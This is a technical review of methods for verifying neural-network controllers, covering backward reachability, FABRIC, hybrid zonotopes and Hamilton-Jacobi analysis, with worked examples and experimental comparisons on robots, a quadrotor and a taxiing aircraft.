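Mapping the safe region also limits how much adaptive splitting can reduce the number of boxes. Suppose the safe part of a square is everything below one diagonal, and a perfect verifier can classify any box that lies wholly on one side. Cutting a box on the diagonal into quarters settles two of them and leaves the other two on the diagonal. To reach the resolution of a 32 × 32 grid, the adaptive method tests 125 boxes instead of 1,024. But the boundary of a six-dimensional region is five-dimensional. At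 the same resolution, the full grid has 32⁶ boxes, about a billion, and the number along the boundary is on the order of 32⁵, or 34 million. Adaptive splitting therefore lowers the exponent from six to about five, and an imperfect verifier leaves a thicker band of undecided boxes.

Akinwande and colleagues run one mapping experiment, on a camera-based emergency brake that must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. A generative network produces the camera image from the distance and four random inputs that change at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100 × 100 grid, with cells 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. They ran 5,000 simulations per cell to find failures, then tried to prove that the cells without failures were safe. This left 3,868 cells with neither a failure nor a proof.

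CLIPPER worked only on those cells. It resolved 1,116 and left 2,752, more than a quarter of the whole grid. A calculation that ignores the network appears to account for 1,105 of the resolved cells, which would leave only 11 that depended on analysing the controller. The calculation checks whether drag alone would stop the car in time. If it would, the cell is safe, because the controller cannot command less than zero braking.

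The experiment took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor, an average of nearly two minutes per cell. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need splits on the controller's neurons. CLIPPER can split on neurons, but its rule for choosing splits never selected a neuron in their experiments.

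## Obstacle avoidance: computing unsafe initial states backward

A backward analysis starts from the obstacle and computes which initial states lead to it. The result depends on the obstacle, the plant, the controller and the horizon, but not on the initial set, so one computation can be used for every initial set, whereas a forward analysis has to be repeated for each. In 2019, Tran and colleagues ruled out backward analysis as "generally intractable". In 2022, several studies presented a way to do it approximately, without running the network in reverse.

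### Why a ReLU network has no inverse

Working backward seems to require finding which states make the controller return a given control input, but for a ReLU network there is usually more than one such state. A ReLU outputs zero for every input of zero or less. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, add that the weight matrices inside a network are often not invertible either. The braking controller, for example, turns a distance and a speed into one braking force, so many combinations produce the same force. The set of states that produce a given set of control inputs can even be infinitely large.

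For a linear plant, the exact star method can trace a violation back to the initial states that cause it, but only within the initial set it starts from. Backward analysis is routine for plants without a neural network and can be done, for instance, by solving a differential equation on a grid.

### One step back

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) avoids the inversion by using the limits on the control input. For a linear plant, one step back from a target set, such as an obstacle, works as follows:

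1. Ignore the network. Find a box that contains every state from which some control input within the limits leads to the target. These states are the candidates.
2. Run CROWN forward over the box of candidates to get its lower and upper linear bounds on the network's output.
3. Among the candidates, keep the states from which some control input between the two bounds leads to the target. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable.

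Steps 1 and 3 each solve two linear programs per state variable. The programs search only for pairs of state and control input that jointly satisfy the plant equation and the bounds. None of the steps determines which state belongs to a given control input.

The earlier made-up system, x′ = x − ReLU(0.5x), can represent a robot on a line. The control input u = −ReLU(0.5x) must lie between −4 and 4, and the obstacle occupies positions 1 to 2.

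With these limits, the robot can land on the obstacle only from a position between −3 and 6, so these are the candidates. Over this range, the ReLU's input runs from −1.5 to 3. The ReLU lies above the line x/2 and below the line x/3 + 1, so

−(x/3 + 1) ≤ u ≤ −x/2,  and therefore  2x/3 − 1 ≤ x′ ≤ x/2.

The robot may hit the obstacle if this range of x′ overlaps the interval from 1 to 2. That requires x/2 ≥ 1 and 2x/3 − 1 ≤ 2, so x must lie between 2 and 4.5. The true range is 2 to 4, and the extra part from 4 to 4.5 comes from using a straight line as the upper bound on the ReLU.

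A second pass removes the excess. Between 2 and 4.5 the ReLU's input is always positive, so the linear bounds over this smaller range are exact and the result shrinks to the range from 2 to 4. *DRIP* (2022) repeats this refinement algorithmically, using each result as the domain for the next pass. It can start from the system's whole operating range, so it doesn't need limits on the control input.

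### Outer sets prove safety, inner sets prove failure

The set from 2 to 4.5 is an outer approximation of the backward reachable set, meaning that it contains every state that leads to the obstacle and possibly some that don't. To certify safety over a horizon, the method computes such a set for one step back, two steps back and so on up to the horizon. An initial state outside all of these sets and outside the obstacle cannot be on the obstacle at any of those steps. If the sets are loose, the method can certify fewer states, but the states it does certify are still safe over the horizon.

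A robot at 5 lies outside the one-step set and avoids the obstacle at the next step. It correctly fails the two-step test, because it moves to 2.5 and then to 1.25, which is inside the obstacle. A robot at 4.2 lies inside the one-step set but moves to 2.1, just clear of the obstacle, so being inside an outer set does not prove that the robot will hit the obstacle at that step.

An inner approximation contains only states that lead to the target. To compute one, the method requires that every control input between the linear bounds, not just one, leads there. In the example, the whole range from 2x/3 − 1 to x/2 must lie between 1 and 2, which holds for x between 3 and 4. The network's actual output lies between the bounds, so the robot certainly hits the obstacle from all these positions.

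| Set | Positions | What it proves about the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | −3 to 6 | no collision from outside |
| Outer set | 2 to 4.5 | no collision from outside |
| True set | 2 to 4 | collision from inside only |
| Inner set | 3 to 4 | collision from everywhere inside |

Everett and colleagues had already derived a formula for inner sets in 2021. It sometimes returns an empty set, in which case splitting the candidates can help. An inner set can rule out a whole region of initial states at once, but it cannot certify safety because it may miss states that collide. If the target is a goal instead of an obstacle, the inner set is the useful one because every state in it is certain to reach the goal.

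### Several steps back

The simplest way to go further back is to use each outer box as the next target, but then error accumulates with every step. The alternative is to keep the constraints of all the steps in the same linear program, so that a state is included only if a whole sequence of permitted moves leads from it to the target.

Rober, Katz and colleagues compared three algorithms on the double integrator. BReach-LP computes the sets one step at a time. ReBReach-LP does the same, then tightens the sets in a second pass that uses the constraints from all steps. HyBReach-LP, the new algorithm, applies those constraints during the first pass. They measured error as the excess area of the last set relative to the smallest box around the true set.

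| Algorithm | Original time (s) | Time after speed-ups (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 1.54 | 0.86 | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 2.24 | 0.84 | 4.7 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.41 | 1.43 | 3.0 |

The speed-ups come from solving many similar linear programs together and skipping those that cannot change the result. With these speed-ups, the combined constraints of HyBReach-LP took no extra time and reduced the error by four-fifths.

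Splitting the box of candidates reduces the error further, just as splitting the initial set does in a forward analysis. Rober, Katz and colleagues use random simulations to choose where to split. Their algorithm draws a box around the simulated states that reach the target, then repeatedly splits the part of the candidate set farthest from this box. On the double integrator, it took 2 seconds to reach the lowest error possible with this kind of splitting, while a uniform grid of 144 boxes had not reached it after 5 seconds.

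That lowest error was still above zero. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the later part of each run. When the computation moves two steps back, it needs linear bounds that hold over the whole one-step set. It can no longer use the tighter bounds for the separate parts of that set, and finer cuts two steps back cannot replace them. Rotated boxes did not remove the problem.

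Their solution is to split the target as well. Each piece of the target has its own, smaller backward sets, so the bounds stay tight at every step. On the double integrator, over five steps, this reduced the error nearly tenfold for the same computing time. By their formula, two of their configurations need 2,880 linear programs each. One splits only the candidates, into 144 parts, and its error stayed at the minimum reachable without splitting the target. The other splits the target into 16 pieces and the candidates for each piece into 9 parts, and its error was close to zero.

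### Robots and a quadrotor

In the main obstacle-avoidance experiment, Rober, Katz and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to steer a ground robot around a square obstacle. The network imitated a hand-written steering rule, so this was not reinforcement learning. The obstacle was 2 units wide and centred on the origin. The robot started in a square 1 unit wide, centred 5 units to the left of the origin, and its starting point determined whether it passed above or below the obstacle.

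Forward analysis with Reach-LP took 0.5 seconds but could not prove safety. Because a ReLU network is continuous, robots that start near the dividing line fill the space between the two groups, and the true reachable set bends around the obstacle. A convex set that contains both groups also covers the obstacle. When Rober, Katz and colleagues moved the initial square up by 1 unit, every robot passed above the obstacle and Reach-LP succeeded. Splitting the original square could also help in principle, but they thought it would be difficult in practice because the cut would have to follow the dividing line exactly.

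HyBReach-LP proved the original square safe in 2 seconds, with the candidates split into 12 parts. The controller pushes the robot away from the obstacle, so the backward sets stayed near the obstacle and far from the initial square. A second network, trained with a deliberate fault, sent the robot into the obstacle from some states. Its backward sets grew until they overlapped the initial square, so HyBReach-LP could not certify the square as safe.

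In a nonlinear version of the robot, the network sets a speed and a heading, and the position changes with the sine and cosine of the heading. The algorithm for this case, BReach-MILP, encloses the robot's dynamics between piecewise linear bounds and encodes the ReLU network exactly, so it has to solve mixed-integer programs instead of linear programs. It certified the robot as safe for nine steps, but the backward sets also revealed a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. They extended to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should have been driving away.

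The cause was that headings were numbered from 0 to 2π, and both of those values point right. The network had to return a value near 0 just above the horizontal axis and a value near 2π just below it. Because the network is a continuous function, its output has to pass through π between them, and π points left. A robot close to the axis on the right-hand side could therefore turn back into the obstacle. Simulations from the first backward set confirmed the collisions. Numbering the headings from −π to π would have moved the fault to the left-hand side, where the robot starts, and made the system unsafe. A forward proof from the initial square could have succeeded without revealing this fault.

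The largest experiment covered six steps of a linear quadrotor model with six state variables and a controller with two 20-neuron layers. Proving safety with a uniform grid required splitting each variable into at least five parts, which gives 15,625 boxes.

| Splitting | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Uniform, original code | 3,796 |
| Uniform, with both speed-ups | 1,365 |
| Guided, with both speed-ups | 28 |

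The guided version used a budget of only 750 boxes, and its proof extends past the six-step horizon to all later times. The first backward set lay entirely inside the target, so no state outside the target can enter it in one step, and therefore none can enter it later. However, the target only includes states in which each velocity is at most 1 unit per second in either direction. Unless the model's operating range already excludes higher speeds, the proof does not rule out a quadrotor passing through the obstacle's position faster than that.

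In all these experiments, the backward horizons that the studies report are short, at most nine steps, compared with 50 in the braking search.

### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine a long forward analysis with a short backward one. Because their systems are nonlinear and have disturbances, there are two kinds of backward set. The may-set contains the states from which at least one possible run reaches the target, and the must-set contains those from which every possible run does. Proving avoidance requires an outer approximation of the may-set of the unsafe states, while proving that the system reaches its goal requires an inner approximation of the must-set of the goal.

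For avoidance, FABRIC works in four steps:

1. Divide the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps.
2. Compute over-approximated reachable sets from the initial set for F steps, and check that none of them touches the unsafe states.
3. Compute outer backward sets from the unsafe states for up to B steps, and take the union of these sets and the unsafe states.
4. If the last forward set does not touch this union, the system is safe for all F + B steps.

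Any run that reaches an unsafe state after step F must be inside one of the backward sets at step F. These sets and the last forward set are all overestimates, so if the last forward set does not intersect the union of the backward sets, no run can reach an unsafe state after step F. If they do intersect, the test is inconclusive. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the last forward set must instead lie completely inside the inner backward set.

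#### Computing the two kinds of set

An algorithm called DRiPy computes the outer sets, extending the repeated passes of *DRIP* to nonlinear plants. It encloses each nonlinear term of the plant in a set of polyhedra and solves two mixed-integer programs per state variable. The resulting box becomes the domain for the next pass. In the experiments, DRiPy stopped after ten passes, or earlier if a pass shrank the volume by less than about 1 per cent. It can also treat several time steps together.

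Akinwande and colleagues compared it with HyBReach-MILP, a version of the 2022 algorithm for nonlinear plants, over five backward steps. The table gives their results for the smallest controllers.

| Problem | HyBReach-MILP: time (s), volume | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating actuator | 1.1, 0.144 | 1.6, 0.167 | 5.2, 0.042 |
| Unicycle | 5,501, 1,840 | 61, 151 | 1,898, 40 |
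| Attitude control | 1,872, 373,000 | 78, 25,700 | 1,166, 125 |

In the attitude problem, which has six state variables, the operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. The HyBReach-MILP set filled 63 per cent of it, so it ruled out only 37 per cent. The set from repeated passes filled 0.02 per cent. Part of the difference arose because HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit on the harder problems and returned the loose bounds it had at that point.

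Inner sets are harder to compute. The most successful of the three methods, CRISP, samples states from the outer set and keeps those that are certain to reach the target. It then finds a large box inside the convex hull of these samples. A forward analysis must confirm that the whole box ends up in the target. If the check fails, CRISP samples again within that box. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward check succeeds, and CLEAN looks for a large box that contains no failing samples.

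An earlier tool, BURNS, found inner sets almost twice as large for the cart, though without the forward check. It found no usable set for the other two problems, where all three new methods succeeded. For attitude control, CRISP took about an hour and a half.

#### What the combination gains

FABRIC used 5 backward steps out of 20 for the cart, 3 out of 50 for the unicycle and 2 out of 10 for attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues used mostly forward steps because backward steps take more computation. For each problem, they trained controllers of three sizes to imitate model predictive control. The times below are in seconds and are for the largest controller.

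| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, avoidance | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating actuator | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

For avoidance alone, FABRIC was about seven times as fast as the forward analysis on the unicycle and 1.7 times as fast on attitude control. On the cart, the backward part took longer than the whole forward proof. A forward run proves both avoidance and reaching the goal, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When both are required, FABRIC was still 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle but took twice as long as the forward analysis on attitude control.

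On the unicycle, replacing only the last three of 50 forward steps saved most of the computing time. A likely reason is that the forward sets are largest at the end of the horizon, which makes those steps the slowest to compute.

This comparison uses OvertPoly as the forward method, not the newer and much faster CLIPPER. Whether backward steps would also speed up CLIPPER is an open question.

The backward sets are also valid only for runs that stay within the operating domain. For the unicycle, the published domain limits the speed to 1, but the initial speed is about 1.5. This is probably a misprint. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should still correct it first, because a domain that is too small can exclude states that lead to a collision.

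FABRIC gives a yes-or-no result for one initial set and does not map the safe initial states. Its outer backward sets could help build such a map, since every state outside them is safe for the number of steps they cover. With two to five backward steps, however, the map would cover only the last moments before a collision.

### Exact backward sets with hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute backward sets exactly for one class of systems. They use hybrid zonotopes. Like a star set, a hybrid zonotope has a centre, basis vectors and linear constraints on the weights. Some of the weights can take any value from −1 to 1, and others can only be −1 or 1:

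Z = { c + Gξ + Hη : −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1, ηⱼ = −1 or 1, Aξ + Bη = b }.

Each choice of values for the two-valued weights η gives one convex piece, so a hybrid zonotope with n such weights can represent up to 2ⁿ pieces. The graph of a ReLU has two straight parts, so one two-valued weight is enough to switch between them.

The method computes pairs of states, each made up of an initial state and the state the system reaches from it after t steps. The forward set contains the second state of every pair. The backward set contains the initial state of every pair whose second state lies in the target, so computing it only requires running the network forward.

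In the made-up robot example, the pairs for positions between −3 and 6 form two line segments, one from (−3, −3) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (6, 3). Keeping only the pairs with x′ between 1 and 2 leaves the segment from (2, 1) to (4, 2). The initial positions on this segment run from 2 to 4, so a single pass finds the exact backward set.

The number of two-valued weights grows with every time step and every neuron that can change sign. To limit it, Zhang and Xu replace the exact ReLU graphs of some of these neurons with triangles that enclose them, which makes the result an outer approximation. They rank the neurons by triangle area, which measures how much precision the replacement would lose, and replace graphs until the number of two-valued weights is within a chosen limit. The user can trade precision for speed by changing this limit.

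The method applies to recurrent networks with ReLU activations. A recurrent network's output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Zhang and Xu use one such network as the controller and another as a model of the plant. The backward sets are therefore exact for the learned model but not for the real plant.

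## Controllers trained on a learned model: the Hamilton-Jacobi method

Zhang and Xu's backward sets are exact only for a learned model of the plant. The same difficulty arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where a neural network first learns from recorded data how the state changes after each action, and the training algorithm then uses this model to improve the controller. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang look for the initial states from which such a controller satisfies its safety constraints. Like the methods based on linear programs, theirs works backward from the unsafe states, but it uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation whose solution gives every initial state a safety score.

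### A score for every initial state

The method describes the unsafe states by a function l that is zero or negative on them and positive everywhere else. This function is usually the distance to the edge of the unsafe set, made negative inside the set. Methods that represent a set this way are called level-set methods. The set can have dents or consist of separate pieces, which a single box or star set cannot represent.

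The score V(x, t) is the lowest value of l that the system can reach by the horizon T if it starts in state x at time t and the model's error is as harmful as possible. If V(x, 0) is positive, no run from x reaches an unsafe state. If it is zero or negative, at least one permitted error leads to failure.

The score now is the smaller of two numbers: l at the present state, and the worst score a moment later. For ever shorter moments, this rule becomes a differential equation. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write it for an unsafe set as

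min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0,  V(x, T) = l(x).

With a fixed controller π and a learned model f̂, the term H, called the Hamiltonian, is

H = min over d in D of ∇V · ( f̂(x, π(x)) + d ).

- f̂(x, π(x)) is the rate at which the model expects the state to change under the controller's action.
- d is the model's error, and D is the set of errors that the analysis allows.
- ∇V is the gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises in each state variable.
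- H is the rate of change of the score along the run when the error is as harmful as possible.
- l(x) − V can never be negative, so a run that enters the unsafe set and leaves it again keeps its bad score.

The solver starts at time T, where V equals l, and works backward to time 0. If the error in each variable lies between −Dᵢ and Dᵢ, the worst error always pushes against the slope, and

H = ∇V · f̂(x, π(x)) − Σ |∂V/∂xᵢ|·Dᵢ.

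Gupta and Hwang's main equation has a plus sign before the sum because they derive it for a goal that the worst-case error keeps the system from reaching. They note that the error must minimise H when the target is an unsafe set, so anyone who reuses the equation for that case has to change the plus sign to a minus.

A continuous version of the earlier robot on a line shows what the sign does. The robot moves according to dx/dt = −½·ReLU(x) + d, the obstacle occupies positions 1 to 2, and the horizon is 1 second. With l(x) = |x − 1.5| − 0.5, the scores are:

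| Start | V(x, 0) without model error | V(x, 0) with errors up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| 3.4 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 4.0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Without model error, the robot hits the obstacle from every position between 1 and 3.30. Errors of up to 0.1 extend this range to 3.43. With the plus sign, the range would end at 3.17, and the method would classify 3.2 as safe even though the robot hits the obstacle from there without any model error.

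The standard Hamilton-Jacobi equation also lets the controller choose the best action at every moment, so its solution gives the avoidable region. Fixing the controller's policy π removes that choice, so the solution gives the safe region for that controller.

### From an unsafe policy to its safe initial states

A reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets at all times up to the horizon. Gupta and Hwang first compute the forward tube from the initial set. If this tube does not intersect any obstacle, the whole initial set is safe. If it does intersect one, they call the policy unsafe, although "uncertain" would be more accurate, because the intersection may depend on a model error that never occurs. They then compute the backward tube from the obstacles and remove it from the initial set. The remaining states form the safe initial set.

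Gupta and Hwang's first system is a ground robot whose state is its x and y coordinates. The policy sets a speed and a direction. The robot starts within 0.7 units of the origin and must reach a goal around (6, 4.5) without hitting two rectangular obstacles, centred on (1.5, 4.5) and (4, 1.5). They trained three models of the robot, on 300, 600 and 1,000 recorded transitions. For each model they tested three policies, trained for 100, 300 and 600 episodes.

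All nine policies avoided the first obstacle but hit the second from some or all of the initial states. Forward tubes computed with the true dynamics led to the same conclusions. One policy, trained for 100 episodes on the model learned from the most data, had no safe initial states. Among the other policies, the size of the safe part of the initial set showed no consistent trend with more data or longer training.

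A policy can fail from some starts and still be reliable from others because the obstacle blocks only some of its runs. This robot's position alone determines where it goes next, so without model error two different runs can never cross, and runs that start side by side stay in order. The run that just grazes the obstacle, traced back to the initial circle, therefore separates the safe starts from the unsafe ones. An operator can use the policy from the safe starts if they know the robot's starting position accurately enough.

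The second system is an aerial vehicle with three coordinates that must fly past two tall cylinders. Under its policy, the vehicle also hit one of the cylinders from part of the initial set. The computed safe set was smaller than the one Gupta and Hwang estimated from randomly sampled runs, so the method was cautious here. For the ground robot's second and third models, they report small differences between the computed and sampled sets.

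### How exact the tube is

Gupta and Hwang describe the tube as exact, in contrast to methods that enclose curved sets in polyhedra. This is correct for the true solution of the differential equation, which contains exactly the states from which the learned model, with some error from D, reaches the unsafe set. But a computer only approximates that solution. It stores V at grid points and estimates the slopes from neighbouring points, and Gupta and Hwang's scheme adds some artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable.

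Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that grid solvers generally do not account for this error. The computed tube becomes exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero. On any actual grid, it may be slightly too large or too small, so it isn't a sound over-approximation, unlike the looser sets from box and star methods.

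The size of the error depends on the problem. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, checked a new solver against an established library. On a standard pursuit problem with three state variables, the number of grid cells in the two tubes differed by at most 0.04 per cent. In problems with four variables, the scores differed by about 0.35 on a scale of about 2.6 at the same resolution. They found that switching to faster, less precise arithmetic can change whether a state is judged safe in a thin band along the tube's edge, and they recommend treating that band as uncertain.

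For systems that advance in discrete steps, Tabbara and colleagues simulate one step from the centre of each grid cell and draw a box around the result, large enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell. If the system can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.2 and the cell extends 0.05 from its centre, the box must extend 0.06 from the simulated state. The cell then receives the worst score among the cells the box touches. This score is a lower bound on the true one, so a positive value proves the whole cell safe. The method splits cells that remain undecided. It chooses the control inputs itself, so using it for a fixed neural policy would also require bounds on the network's output over each cell.

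### What the model's error set covers

Even a perfect solution would apply only to the learned model and the errors in D. In the cruise-control experiments, verdicts differed between two hand-written vehicle models. Here the model is learned, so its accuracy depends on data.

Gupta and Hwang estimate D from transitions held back from training. For each state variable, they compute the standard deviation σ of the prediction errors and allow errors between −3σ and 3σ. For the x coordinate, σ fell from 0.00114 with 300 training samples to 0.00031 with 1,000. If 100 successive predictions were all off by 3σ in the same direction, the errors would add up to 0.34 units with 300 samples and 0.09 with 1,000, ignoring any correction by the policy. In an initial circle with a radius of 0.7, an error of 0.34 is large enough to move the dividing line considerably.

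They call this a high-confidence set, and errors can fall outside it. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 99.73 per cent of them fall within 3σ. With two variables and 100 independent predictions, the chance that every error falls within 3σ is about 58 per cent. A single larger error rarely causes a crash, but the proof no longer covers a run that contains one.

In practice the errors aren't independent either. A learned model has the same error each time the robot passes the same spot, and its errors tend to be largest where it had little training data. A standard deviation taken over the whole validation set can understate the errors there, especially if the validation runs rarely went to those spots.

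A guaranteed bound on the model's error would remove this gap. If the true rate of change were within D of the model's prediction in every state a run could reach, a positive score would prove the real system safe, leaving aside the grid error. For the two cruise-control models, a bound on drag could provide this guarantee.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) estimates how quickly the learned model's error can change between states. If the model is off by 0.001 at a recorded state and the error can change by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, then 0.1 units away the model is off by at most 0.006. This bound covers the states between the data points and grows where data are sparse. But the maximum rate of change is an estimate, valid only with a chosen probability. In the paper's experiments, a planner that used the same learned model without the bound could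 become unsafe.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the error margin from the model's errors on separate calibration data. It then shows, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that the system is likely to stay safe over the horizon. Standard conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data. A new policy can break that assumption by steering the system into states that the old policy seldom visited.

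### Why the grid limits the number of state variables

Like the uniform grids of boxes for splitting an initial set, the grid for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable and 4 bytes per point, it needs this much memory:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 41 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4.1 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 416 megabytes |
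| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |

Computing time grows even faster, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. With n variables, it is roughly proportional to the number of points per variable raised to the power n + 1. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and in 222 milliseconds with 51, about 14 times as long, compared with the factor of 12 expected from this rule. Their solver runs on a graphics processor and is fast enough to recompute some tubes while a robot is moving, but they stress that computing time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

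Using a coarser grid for some variables helps a little. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) solves a five-variable example on 159 million points by giving two of the variables only 13 and 17 points. Gupta and Hwang do not consider the limit on the number of variables a problem, because the toolbox they used had handled problems with ten. But a direct grid for ten variables would need ten billion points even with only ten per variable, so those results must rely on a shortcut, such as breaking the system into smaller parts, which not every system allows.

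Another way past the limit is to train a neural network to approximate V. The network can be wrong, so its safe set is only a candidate. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects the candidate with conformal prediction, which limits, with a chosen confidence, the share of unsafe states in the set. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) aim for a proof in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. They use a solver that either confirms a bound on the network's error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation over the whole domain or returns a state that violates the bound. They then train the network further on the violations.

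### When the controller misjudges the state

Both the braking study and Gupta and Hwang's experiments assume that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues drop this assumption. In their method, RoVer-CoRe, the controller receives an estimate x + e, where the error e can take any value within given bounds. For a fixed controller, this error is just another disturbance:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d).

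The worst e is hard to find because e passes through the controller. Lin and colleagues can find it exactly if the controller is a simple formula or is stored as a table. For a neural network, they use the verification tool α,β-CROWN to bound the actions the network could take under any permitted error, then assume the worst action within those bounds. This can only lower H, and therefore V, so the tube can become larger but still contains every unsafe state.

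#### A taxiing aircraft

In the first test, an aircraft follows the centreline of a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and computed the tube for several error bounds, each wide enough to contain a given share of the measured errors. Each computation covered 20 seconds of motion, used a grid with 101 points for each of the three state variables, and took at most 2 seconds to run.

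The initial state was safe with bounds that contained up to 99.68 per cent of the measured errors. At 99.7 per cent, the steering formula failed with its original two constants but passed with other values. The remaining 0.32 per cent matters because the camera takes many images. If it took ten images a second and each had an independent 0.32 per cent chance of a larger error, nearly half of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. The guarantee would not apply to those runs, though they would not necessarily end off the runway.

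#### A rover in the dark

The second test uses a rover that drives around obstacles at 1 metre per second at night. With its headlights off, its position estimate gets worse by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and its heading estimate by up to 0.02 radians per second. Lin and colleagues analysed a model predictive controller and a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's actions took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds. The network's tubes were larger than the original controller's, partly because the network imitates the controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its actions are loose.

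They also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random estimation errors. The results settled after about a tenth of the runs, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states found by solving the equation. Random errors tend to cancel out, so they are unlikely to produce the worst case, which requires errors that keep pushing in the same direction. More runs of the same kind were therefore unlikely to help. For the original controller, the analysis also produced specific sequences of errors that ended in a collision.

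Finally, they compared the method with *NNV* 2.0, a later version of the toolbox from the braking study, on a rover with one round obstacle and constant error bounds. The table gives the volumes of the backward tubes in square metres times radians. The last column, a further calculation, subtracts the obstacle itself, which has a volume of 19.7 and belongs to both tubes.

| Horizon (s) | RoVer-CoRe | *NNV* 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
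|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In the last column, *NNV* adds about four times as much volume as RoVer-CoRe at every horizon. The overall ratio rises because the obstacle makes up a shrinking share of both tubes. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise to errors that accumulate in *NNV* because it encloses the set in a box after every step, but the last column does not support that explanation. RoVer-CoRe still has a large advantage, and it took about half a minute on a graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for *NNV* on 24 processor cores.

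#### Whether the guarantee is a proof

Lin and colleagues call their result for the neural controller "conservative but sound". The bounds on the network's actions are sound, but the grid solver that uses them doesn't bound its own numerical error. By the standard that Tabbara and colleagues apply, the result is therefore an accurate calculation but not yet a proof, and it is least certain for states near the edge of the tube. A proven limit on the grid error would close this gap, because any state whose score exceeded that limit would be safe. The guarantee would still depend on the plant equations and the assumed error bounds. For the aircraft, those bounds come from test images, so they carry the same kind of uncertainty as Gupta and Hwang's 3σ.

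Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, replace the fixed error bounds with the uncertainty that the robot's own estimator computes. Adding this uncertainty to the state raises the number of variables to six or nine, so they train a network to approximate V. They also have a different aim, which is to compute a safety filter that overrides a controller when necessary. In 2,000 simulated flights past an obstacle, a small quadrotor crashed in 70.8 per cent of runs with an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter and in none with the stricter of two versions of the new filter.

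For two position coordinates, the robot is outside the unsafe set with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent at any one moment, if the estimator reports its uncertainty correctly. This guarantee does not cover a whole run. Adding the failure probabilities, each at most 1.1 per cent, only bounds the chance of failure at 99 per cent after 90 moments. In the one case where the network could be checked against a grid, it also marked 4 to 9 per cent of the unsafe region as safe.

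## Initial sets that stay safe for all time

Almost every proof so far covers a fixed horizon, but a computation over a single step can sometimes prove safety for all time. Suppose the controller and the plant together take every state in a set to a state in the same set. Then a run that starts in the set never leaves it, because the same argument applies at every step. Such a set is called an invariant set, or forward-invariant set. If it contains no unsafe states, every state in it is a safe initial state with no time limit.

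In terms of reachable sets, the condition is R₁ ⊆ X₀, and a sound over-approximation of R₁ is enough to prove it.

### A worked example

Let x be a vehicle's sideways deviation from its path, which doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it:

x′ = 2x + u.

The controller returns u = −2.5x, limited to the range −1 to 1, which a network with two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. When x is between −0.4 and 0.4, the limits have no effect, so x′ = −0.5x. Above 0.4, x′ = 2x − 1, and below −0.4, x′ = 2x + 1. Deviations of more than 1.5 in either direction are unsafe.

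From the initial set [−0.9, 0.9], the next states fill [−0.8, 0.8]. This range lies inside the initial set, so the vehicle stays safe forever. An over-approximation that extends the range by less than 0.1 on each side would still prove this. Treating the state x and control input u as independent gives [−2.8, 2.8], which is too wide to prove safety. A one-step proof therefore also depends on preserving the link between x and u.

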